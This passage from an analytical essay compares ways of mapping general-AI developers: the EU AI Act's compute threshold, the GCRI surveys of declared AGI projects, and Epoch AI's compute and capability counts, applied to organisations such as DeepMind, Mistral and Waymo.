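| Composing music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Making sound effects, with poor speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |

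In six of the ten examples, the criterion indicates a general-purpose model, but the Commission concludes that the model is not one. All eight specialised models have ten times the required compute, and the Commission decides each case by judging the model's range of tasks. The criterion is therefore useful for quickly finding models worth examining, but it is poor at separating general models from narrow ones that use a lot of compute.

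The two image-editing rows also fit the criterion badly. It requires generating images from text, but a model that sharpens photographs starts from an image. The Commission treated the ability to generate images as enough in these examples, perhaps because it adapted them from a draft that covered any kind of image generation.

### Why the threshold rose from 10²² to 10²³

That draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for models that generate text or images. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened the consultation in April 2025. Both versions start from recital 98, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and trained on "a large amount of data" should count as general, though the recital doesn't define a large amount.

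A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10²³ after about 17 trillion, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Choosing a threshold therefore meant deciding how much training data counts as a large amount. The AI Office based its lower figure partly on models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission later removed these models because it decided they were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The eight models in its final calculation were trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

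One of those eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Under the draft, it would have been presumed general-purpose, but it falls just below the final threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's commentary, concluded that fewer models would be presumed general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another firm's comparison, noted that the final text also dropped the language of legal presumption.

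The AI Office's draft listed a model trained only on computer code as a possible example of a narrow model. The final version omits this example, probably rightly. Writing code is in a sense one task, but a model that does it well can write programs for almost any other task on a computer.

### General models in narrow products

A product can be much narrower than the model inside it. Suppose a company instructs its language model to answer only questions about gas bills. Customers see a narrow tool, but the model is still general-purpose under Article 3(63), because the definition applies however the model reaches the market. The European Commission confirms in its published answers that a model inside an application can count as being on the market. The developer also cannot avoid this classification by specialising the model further. Orrick notes that the final guidelines treat the original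 developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

A company that builds a narrow product on somebody else's general model normally becomes responsible for a general-purpose model of its own only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify the model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train six of the eight models in the Commission's calculation. Most companies that adapt a model will use far less.

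These rules suit a map of AI developers quite well. The company with the gas-bill tool could remove its instruction at any time and have a general system, so it belongs with the developers of general AI. A customer that rents the tool can't remove the instruction.

Generality is a matter of degree, and no rule removes that problem. Todd describes breadth as a continuous scale on which any cut-off is arbitrary, although the human level is a natural choice. The EU's threshold is far lower because it serves a different purpose. A model can be far from AGI and still be general enough that the companies building on it need documentation.

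### Measuring generality directly

Measuring what models can do would be better than inferring it from compute, if the measurements were good enough. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office called benchmarks too immature for reliable criteria, but it was willing to use them in individual cases. One example was a speech model that fell outside the presumption but did as well as text models on a similar range of tasks. The final guidelines leave open whether the Commission will use benchmarks later.

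The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, provided scientific evidence for the guidelines. It also set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classifying models, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines still use a compute threshold rather than a score for generality.

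*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a detailed method for such a measurement. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including some that Hendrycks and colleagues did not list separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Evaluators would give an AI system private tests of each faculty, then give the same tests under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Each faculty would get its own percentile, so the results would show, for example, that a system beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, a difference that an average might hide.

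The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough to produce real ones, because they leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and because many of their questions are public, so models may have seen them in training.

Evaluators also have to decide what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools and built-in instructions, but acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness, the software around it. The harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that avoid the cultural knowledge models usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports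 that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

The same benchmark shows how quickly a fixed test can go out of date. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and no leading model reached 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, while human testers solved every environment. A law defining generality by this test would have covered no model at first and needed rewriting by September 2026. ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

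The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded to NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that "AGI has arrived". It compared GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that no test is generally accepted. It also warned against crediting one system with another's abilities. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger, unreleased model, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. That distinction matters when judging Astra, but a map of developers can reasonably credit OpenAI with both models' work.

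### The eight organisations

The EU's test is the most practical for the eight test cases because it needs only rough public information. The results below come from applying the Commission's criterion and examples to each organisation's main system, and are not official rulings.

| Organisation | Main system | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini models | General | Large models that generate language and do many tasks |
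| DeepSeek | Large language models | General | Same |
| Mistral | Large language models | General | Same |
| Safe Superintelligence | None released | No result | Nothing to test, and the definition excludes models still in research |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design engine | Narrow | Predicts biochemical properties, much like the Commission's models of physical systems |
| Waymo | Driving software | Narrow | Drives cars and does not offer language or image generation as a product |
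| NVIDIA | Chips | Not applicable | A chip is not a model, though NVIDIA's own large language model is general |
| Palantir | Data and decision software | Not applicable | The software is not a model, and the general models inside it come mostly from other firms |

Raising the threshold from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP would not change any of these results. The developers of general models are far above both figures. Mistral, for example, is on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other organisations' results don't depend on compute.

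Waymo's result is less certain than it looks in the table, because it describes the finished driving system. If Waymo had trained a general model as a component, that model could pass the test even though Waymo used it only for driving. Safe Superintelligence could have the most general system of the eight or none at all, and a test of released models would give the same blank result either way.

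## Counting organisations by what they say they are building

A map based on stated aims can include Safe Superintelligence, which is named after what it aims to build, and anyone else who plans to build AGI but hasn't got far yet. Making such a map requires a lot of reading and some judgement about whom to believe, but no estimates of compute or capability.

The most thorough counts are two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. The first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), covers 45 projects in 30 countries. The second, published in 2020 by Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, covers 72 projects in 37 countries. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since.

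### How the surveys worked

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, Baum went through 11 earlier surveys of the technical literature, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, and two online lists of projects. Baum also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar and drew on prior knowledge of the field.

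Fitzgerald and colleagues brought these sources up to date and added three more: Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They did most of the work between June and September 2020, mainly in English and entirely from published information. Each candidate went into one of five categories:

1. Active projects, which had worked towards AGI at some point in 2018–2020. These are the 72.
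2. Inactive projects, which had worked towards AGI in 2015–2017 and about which there was something new to record.
3. Other notable projects, 69 in all. They include defunct academic projects, makers of brain-inspired chips, safety researchers and the AI groups of big technology companies.
4. Projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. There were 39.
5. Projects not worth mentioning.

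A project counted as active if it had any visible update within the three years. The update didn't have to show technical progress, because a project might keep its research private. Even a project that had closed in 2019 counted, so the 72 include Brain2Bot, a Nevada company that its founder ran from 2015 to 2019.

For every active project, Fitzgerald and colleagues then recorded seven attributes. Some projects count more than once under institution and stated goal.

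| Attribute | The 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 6 public companies, 6 nonprofits, 3 government, 7 with no institution |
| Source code | 33 open, 5 on request, 34 with none available |
| Military connections | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unknown |
| Lead country | 32 United States, 38 spread over 22 other countries, 2 unknown |
| Stated goal | 38 benefiting humanity, 26 advancing knowledge, 5 transhumanism, 3 profit, 3 ecosystems, 3 animal welfare, 18 unknown |
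| Engagement with safety | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unknown |
| Size | 30 small, 23 small to medium, 13 medium, 2 medium to large, 4 large |

According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, most of the projects fell into three clusters. The first was companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and were working on safety. The second was academic projects that wanted to advance knowledge, and the third was small private companies with various goals. Neither of the last two clusters had any visible safety work.

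These attributes record what projects said about themselves, and people tend to describe themselves favourably. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded Graphen as humanitarian even though it advertised "enterprise-ready" products, because they counted only explicit statements of a goal. They acknowledged that this method probably undercounted profit as a motive.

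A simple count also gives every project the same weight, even though the largest had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, some of which appeared to be one person's hobby.

### The rule on deep learning

The most important decision Fitzgerald and colleagues made in the 2020 survey was to leave out groups that did only deep learning and related work, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the technique behind GPT-6 Astra, Gemini and AlphaFold.

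Their reasons were largely practical. Too many groups were doing deep learning for anyone to check each one, and including them all would have left little to report except that there was "a lot of active deep learning work". The groups that declared an AGI aim were few enough to study individually. Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Some thought it could, since it already showed some generality, while others considered it fundamentally limited and expected AGI to need different algorithms.

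The survey was stricter with deep learning than with other methods. It included deep-learning projects only if they said they were building AGI, while projects using other methods could qualify through the nature of their work. Blue Brain, a Swiss research project, had the stated goal of simulating a mouse brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues included it because they treated brain emulation as a kind of AGI, and it was one of the four largest projects on their list.

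For a small team working by hand, the rule was reasonable, and I don't see an obvious alternative that they could have afforded.

But it largely determined what the survey could find. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the real landscape would differ substantially from the one they described, with major consequences for policy. They recommended investigating how likely that was.

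### What a wider search changed

Most of the increase from 45 projects to 72 came from a more thorough search. Of the 72 projects, 33 had appeared in the 2017 survey and 39 had not, but 24 of those 39 were already active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found one more project that had been active then and had since stopped. The corrected count for 2017 is therefore 45 + 24 + 1 = 70, so the field grew by two projects in three years.

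The new search methods produced 26 of the 39 additions: 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. With Baum's methods alone, Fitzgerald and colleagues would have added only 13 projects to the 33 survivors, for a total of 46.

The wider search also made the field seem more corporate than academic. Of Baum's original 45 projects, 20 were at least partly academic and 11 belonged to private companies. The fuller list for the same year has 21 academic projects and 32 in private companies. Someone choosing between university review boards and company regulation to govern AGI research could easily have drawn opposite conclusions from the two lists.

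The same projects remained the largest. None of the 39 additions was large, and 37 were small or small to medium, meaning roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer. A quick search is therefore enough to find the major declared projects, but not to count all the projects.

Accepting every AGI label would have added 39 projects that showed little AGI work, bringing the total to 111. One of these was a checkers program that its author had tagged as AGI on GitHub. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some people used the term to attract attention, and thought AGI might have become a valuable brand. The number of AGI projects in 2020 was thus 46, 72 or 111, depending on how thoroughly one searched and whether one accepted projects' labels.

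### The list against later events

Fitzgerald and colleagues left 69 notable projects off their list, including Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. They noted that its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but excluded it as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI".

In 2017, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google published the Transformer, a neural-network design that lets each word in a text draw directly on the others. They tested it mainly on machine translation, a fairly narrow purpose, but it turned out to work for a very wide range of tasks. OpenAI published GPT-3, a very large Transformer (the "T" in GPT), in May 2020, just before Fitzgerald and colleagues began collecting their data. In 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

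The exclusion applied the rule fairly, and Google was still on the map through DeepMind. But an analyst who used the list to decide whose research to follow would have missed the group behind the decisive technique. Stated aims are a poor guide to where such techniques will come from, because researchers often don't know how general their inventions are. Both surveys did include Nigel, a personal assistant that the Oregon company Kimera had announced in 2016 as the first commercially deployable AGI.

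Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, only Google, OpenAI and Meta had projects among the 72, and four of the other nine did not exist yet.

The other five already existed in 2020: Huawei, NVIDIA, ByteDance, the Chinese start-up Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco. None of them is among the 69 notable exclusions either. Zhipu may be missing because Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on English-language searches. The other four are more likely missing because the rule gave the researchers no reason to list a company with plenty of money and engineers but no announced plan to build AGI.

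The four later companies are less of a problem for the survey than they seem, because all of them have roots in the three organisations that it got right. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had earlier co-founded OpenAI. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and one of DeepMind's co-founders helped to start Inflection. Anyone who had followed the people as well as the projects would have had some warning.

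Stated aims were the best guide to which developers would matter when combined with project size. The three largest projects in Baum's survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium. Nine years later, DeepMind and OpenAI are among the leading developers of general AI, while the Human Brain Project never produced any. Two out of three is a good record for a list compiled from websites and papers. A stated aim alone was a much weaker sign, since 69 of the 72 projects in the later survey belonged to organisations that are not on Epoch AI's list.

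### Who declares it now

In 2020, few large companies said they aimed to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none. Salesforce's chief scientist reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the researchers found no sign that the company was trying to.

Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) reports that by October 2025 AGI had gone from a fringe idea to a rallying cry for the leading laboratories. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that year that the company was pursuing AGI, and Amazon had a team with AGI in its name. Meta went further and named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

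Without a new survey, the nearest substitutes are short lists. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, cites statements about building AGI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a list of companies that had "explicitly stated they intend to develop AGI", some publicly and others in reply to a questionnaire from the institute.

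Anthropic is on that list, although Aguirre notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and had not explicitly said he wanted to build it. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", by which he means something many people would call AGI. Including Anthropic was surely right, but it shows that even a list of explicit statements involves some interpretation. A stricter reader could have left out one of the world's most important developers.

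Two companies can also declare the same aim and mean different things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI and related terms. A 1997 definition requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could work in almost any industrial or military operation. A looser one requires only a general scope and the ability to generalise well across goals and contexts.

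A company can also change how it describes its goal. OpenAI's 2016 tax filing gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence", according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the company's mission statement over nine filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. A mapmaker should therefore record the date and exact words of each declaration.

### What a declaration is worth

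Developers have an obvious financial reason to announce that they are building AGI. Altman wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Fortune (2025) reported this and noted that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin, and that the predictions helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The computer scientist David Bader argued in *'It's missing something'* (2025) that talk of superintelligence had more to do with competitive positioning than with technical breakthroughs. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as calling AGI "purely a marketing term".

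That verdict goes too far, because a company can use AGI as marketing and still intend to build it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* also describes a funding round, at a valuation of $300 billion, that was explicitly meant to pay for AGI research. A company that attracts researchers and buys computers by promising AGI ends up with the people and machines to attempt it, whatever its original motives.

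Organisations also have reasons not to say they are building AGI. AGI was once slightly disreputable, and Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House avoided any association with it. It is respectable now, but Bloomberg Government reports that it worries some American lawmakers on national security grounds, and a company might prefer not to draw their attention.

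The term AGI can also have legal consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a newsletter by the commentator The Enlightened Spectator, describes a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that changes their partnership terms once OpenAI achieves AGI. A company with such a contract has to be careful about what it claims to have built. The newsletter also quotes Altman calling AGI "a very sloppy term". He may have said this out of legal caution, but he may also have meant it, since definitions of AGI vary so much.

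Counting organisations by what they say they are building would not work for a regulator. If a law applied only to companies that declared an aim of building AGI, any company could escape it by removing that aim from its website.

For other purposes, a declaration is most informative when the organisation has committed money to its stated aim or would lose something by abandoning it. Such a commitment is much better evidence of intent than a tag on GitHub. According to Aguirre, Demis Hassabis has said that pursuing research into general AI was part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 explicitly to develop AGI.

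When a company says it is building AGI, outsiders can also fairly ask how it plans to keep AGI under control. That question would make much less sense for a taxi company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) looked for such plans and found no explicit strategy from OpenAI.

### The eight in their own words

Waymo, the taxi company, has described its mission as being "the world's most trusted driver". Isomorphic Labs wants to "solve all disease". Both aims are ambitious, but neither is a plan to build general AI, so a map based on stated aims leaves both companies out.

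NVIDIA and Palantir are also absent. NVIDIA describes itself as an accelerated computing company. Its chief executive's statement that AGI has arrived is a claim about the state of the technology, not a plan to build it. Fitzgerald and colleagues would probably have grouped NVIDIA's chips with the hardware projects they excluded, such as IBM's work on brain-inspired processors. Palantir describes its products as software that helps organisations connect their data with their decisions.

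Google DeepMind qualifies because of Hassabis's statements. DeepSeek qualifies because it called AGI its "ultimate goal" in the December 2024 technical report on its V3 model.

Safe Superintelligence, with its "one goal and one product", has the clearest declaration of the eight. Under the rules of the 2020 survey, it might have ended up among the 39 projects that offered little evidence for their claims. But Fitzgerald and colleagues did list Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company developing its technology in "stealth mode", and they would probably have listed Safe Superintelligence too because of its investors and computing deals.

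Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that the rhetoric about AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. The 2020 rule excludes deep-learning companies that reject the idea of AGI. Yet Mistral trains large general language models, just as DeepSeek does, and the main difference between them under this rule is what they say about the future. Anyone using stated aims to find developers of general AI would have to add Mistral as an exception.

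## Counting developers by their models and resources

Mistral returns to the map if developers are counted by what they have trained instead of what they say about the future. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP includes two of Mistral's. It includes none of DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's best model was clearly better than Mistral's at the time. Training compute is only an indirect measure of capability, and DeepSeek gets more capability out of each operation than most developers do.

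### Estimating a number that companies keep secret

Compute is a popular proxy because it correlates fairly well with model performance. A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more text, which generally improves its benchmark scores. Counting developers by compute also excludes hobbyists on GitHub, because compute costs money. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the price of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

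If a developer publishes its model's parameters and training tokens, the usual six-operations formula gives the answer. If it doesn't, the hardware may be enough:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that rate for 95 days, training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The share of peak performance is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) allows for 20% to 60%, which would put GPT-4 between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

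Sometimes training compute can only be estimated from cost. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud company's rental rates. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which could correspond to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

When a company discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores:

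1. It collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because the secretive companies are probably efficient too.
3. It reads off the compute that would match the unknown model's score on each benchmark, and takes the median.

To test this method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the checks were:

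| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the estimate puts the figure higher. Alibaba stayed off the list because Epoch AI had the true figure. A more secretive company with an identical model could have been listed.

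The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error of the four because the method infers high compute from good results. It therefore overestimates the compute of any developer that gets good results using less compute than usual. For a company that discloses nothing, such an estimate is a capability score converted into FLOP.

### How many models, and how many developers

The number of large models depends heavily on the threshold and the date:

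| Threshold (FLOP) | Date of count | Models found | Possible extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | April 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| 10²³ | May 2025 | At least 324 | Not given |
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33 | 22 |

The first row comes from Rahman and colleagues and the others from Epoch AI's later work. The count above 10²³ quadrupled in about a year, although some of the increase may reflect better searching.

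These are counts of models, but mapping actors requires counting developers. The 33 models above 10²⁵ came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and nine other developers had the remaining 14.

Nobody appears to have published a newer count of developers above 10²⁵ FLOP. There should be at least 13 by now, because Epoch AI later estimated that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labelled that estimate speculative.

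The list of 12 also depends on uncertain compute estimates and an arbitrary threshold. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10²⁵ would remove a third of the developers (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and NVIDIA) and leave Mistral just above the line at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

For forecasting who will build AGI first, the list wrongly includes Aramco and wrongly omits DeepSeek. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, trained a model with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but I know of no forecaster who would call it a contender. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, from December 2025, used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. Aramco would still belong on a list meant only to show who had done large training runs.

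Epoch AI's search method could cause other omissions. Epoch AI closely reviewed seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, and looked for the rest mainly on benchmark leaderboards and Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. This search could miss a developer that was not known for owning chips and stayed off the leaderboards. Rahman and colleagues admitted they did not know how many large models laboratories had trained without announcing them.

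### A fixed line or a moving one

A fixed threshold catches more models every year. To find out how many more, Epoch AI projected the number above 10²⁶ FLOP in four steps:

1. Estimate each year's largest training run from the cost of the cluster, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run. On past trends, the total grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Spread the year's other models below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below.
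3. Draw as many models from that spread as the year is likely to produce. The trend is 18% more each year.
4. Count those above the line.

The low scenario assumes that disappointing progress stops investment from growing after the clusters now under construction. In the high scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
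|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Middle | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| High | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The projection covers only "notable" models, which Epoch AI defines by criteria such as citations, cost, users and record performance. This makes little difference among the models trained with the most compute, but only 156 of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP qualified. More than 200 models also would not mean more than 200 developers, because one developer can train several, as some did among the 33.

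So far, the public record is well below the projection. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the low scenario has about ten models above that level by the start of 2027. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year after Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

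I doubt that so few companies have really crossed the line. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, equivalent to nearly five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a commentator's analysis, suggests that Google sized Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither company has confirmed this, and most models released in 2026 have no compute estimate at all, so the count is probably low more because developers don't disclose their compute than because few have trained large models.

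The largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly than the trend. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Such a run would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had only about 500,000 at the start of 2025, many of which were serving customers.

The alternative to a fixed threshold is a ranking, such as the rule that counts the top five models by compute as frontier models, which Epoch AI has since widened to the top ten. A ranking keeps the list short however fast the industry grows. But one company can fill several of the places, and no company can be sure whether it qualifies if its rivals keep their compute secret.

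A moving line also drops models that are still as capable as before, even as better methods let smaller models match them. Estimates of how much these methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 would take between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. A moving line suits a forecaster who wants to know who is ahead, but someone worried about a particular dangerous ability has reason to want the line to stay fixed or even fall.

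### Distance from the leader

Measuring capability directly avoids some of these problems. The most convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected result is an S-shaped curve,

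expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, which makes it a useful check on counts that do.

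The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. These were each developer's best scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, leaving out developers much further behind:

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
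| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 |
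| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 |

To say who is within six months of the leader, we have to turn points into time, and there are several ways to do it. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in jumps, so a gap measured from one particular model to another comes out too long or too short. The post prefers to fit smooth lines. The choice makes a surprisingly large difference here:

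| Method | Within six months | Within twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Convert points at the recent pace of 14 a year | 6 | 10 |
| Compare with the best score six or twelve months earlier | 5 | 10 |
| Compare with the trend line six or twelve months earlier | 2 | 9 |

With the first method, the six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and xAI. The second removes xAI, whose best model falls less than a tenth of a point short of the record on 1 March 2026. The third leaves only Anthropic and OpenAI, because the trend line was nearly two points above the actual record on that date.

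The twelve-month count is much steadier than the six-month count. Only Thinking Machines Lab moves in or out, so it is fair to say that nine or ten developers are within a year of the leader as of September 2026. The six-month count varies more because many companies are close to the cutoff, and their scores differ by less than the error in those scores. Grok 4.6's score, for example, has a 90% range of 154.5 to 158.3.

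The leaders have improved since September. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174. It would be unfair to compare November scores with other developers' September scores, especially as Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November. That comparison would put Anthropic and OpenAI more than a year ahead of everyone else, but only by assuming that nobody else had improved since September. A December count needs new scores for every developer.

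Scores on the index can also be inflated, because a company can tune its models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so DeepSeek may be further behind than its score suggests. Other developers have no score. ByteDance, for example, is missing from the September data, probably because there weren't enough test results and not because its models are poor.

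### Why compute and capability disagree

Of the ten developers within a year of the leader, six also had a model on the 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other four are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab. Six of the 12 developers on the compute list are not among the ten: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and NVIDIA.

The year or so between the two lists explains part of the difference. But even models of about the same age can have similar capabilities despite very different amounts of training compute. xAI trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it scores 146.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months later and scores 146.5, but it was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute.

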